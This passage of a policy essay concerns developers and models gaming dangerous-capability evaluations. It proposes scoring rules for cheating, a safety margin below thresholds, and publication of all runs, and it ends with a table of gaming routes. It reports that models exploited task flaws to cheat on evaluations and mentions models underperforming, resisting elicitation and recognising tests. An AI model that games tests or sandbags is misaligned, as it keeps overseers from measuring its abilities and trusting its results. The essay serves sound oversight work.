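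Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure put Sol roughly level with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. If a law required extra safeguards above 40 hours, about one working week, Sol would have been below the threshold under the first rule and above it under the other two. A developer that could choose the rule after seeing the results could easily avoid the safeguards.

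Cheating has affected other results too. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated a horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, then lowered it to about 6 hours after reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks.

Fixing the rule for scoring cheating in advance prevents a developer from choosing the most convenient one afterwards, but the rule can still be poor. For example, a model might solve 40 out of 100 tasks honestly, cheat on 30 and fail 30. It scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Nobody knows how many of the 30 it could have solved honestly, so its true ability could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when developers want high scores. In a test of dangerous capability, the same rule lowers the score of a model that cheats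 on tasks it could have solved honestly, so a developer that wants a low score has little reason to stop the cheating.

When a model cheats through a loophole, the safer rule is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. If there is no time, the evaluator should report the full range of scores and base the decision on the upper end. This rule also needs a definition of cheating. The US standards agency NIST defines it by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit instruction. Evaluators should write down that intent before the test, along with how they will treat refusals, crashes and broken tasks. They can't foresee every trick, so someone independent of the developer has to judge new cases.

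### A safety margin below the threshold

Evaluators who follow all these rules may still underestimate a model, which is why Karnofsky suggested a buffer below the dangerous level. To work out its size, let *T* be the dangerous level, *g* the factor by which better elicitation might raise the result, *t* the time until the next test, and *d* the time in which the ability doubles. The developer should then act at

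*T* × 2^(−*t*/*d*) / *g*.

For example, suppose a time horizon of 40 hours is dangerous, tests take place every three months, the horizon doubles every six months, and better elicitation could raise the measured horizon by half. The developer should then act when the measured horizon reaches about 19 hours. Sol's lowest estimate was 11.3 hours, but the confidence interval for that estimate extended to 40. A rule that used the upper end of the interval would have required safeguards even under the most lenient scoring.

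Nobody can be confident about the numbers in this formula, especially if, as Barnett and Thiergart warned, early warning signs and dangerous abilities appear together, so the margin is a guess. A larger margin will burden more harmless models and encourage developers to aim just below the lower line. But getting below that line takes more distortion, which gives an evaluator more to find. In the fairness audits that Godinot and colleagues studied, the number of answers a company had to change rose in proportion to the gap it needed to hide.

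### Publication of all runs

A rule could stop a developer from publishing only its lowest score by requiring it to register each run in advance and publish every result, including those from failed and abandoned runs. Medical researchers register clinical trials for a similar reason.

OpenAI's playbook recommends that reports describe the tested system, budget, number of attempts, elicitation methods and checks for cheating. These details would let readers see when a low score came from a bare prompt, but they would not reveal a second run that the developer left out of the report.

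Publishing everything could also show attackers which prompts and tools worked best. The developer could give a regulator the full log and publish only the number of runs, a general description of their settings and the range of scores. Chip-use records would help the regulator look for unregistered runs, though a short run might not stand out.

Safeguards should depend on the highest valid score. That score may be partly due to luck, so the evaluator should repeat the most successful setup on new tasks before treating it as accurate. A developer might respond to this rule by running fewer tests, since each one adds a chance of a high score. Publishing results therefore works better when a minimum amount of elicitation is also required.

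| Rule | Gaming it blocks | Gaming it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the tested model is the deployed one | Testing a weak model and selling a stronger one | Adding better tools after the test; hiding an ability in both versions |
| Secret and rotating tasks | Training a model to fail known questions | Underperformance across a whole subject; copying questions during the test |
| Required minimum of elicitation | Stopping early; testing with bare prompts or poor tools | Doing only the minimum; training a model to resist elicitation |
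| Unannounced and repeated testing | Preparing a special version for the test; switching models afterwards | Spotting the evaluator's account; models that recognise tests |
| Scoring rules fixed in advance | Choosing the most convenient treatment of cheating or refusals | Lobbying for a lenient rule; disputes over new kinds of cheating |
| Safety margin below the threshold | Landing just under the dangerous level | Aiming below the lower line; arguing for a smaller margin |
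| Publication of all runs | Reporting only the lowest score | Unregistered runs; running fewer tests |
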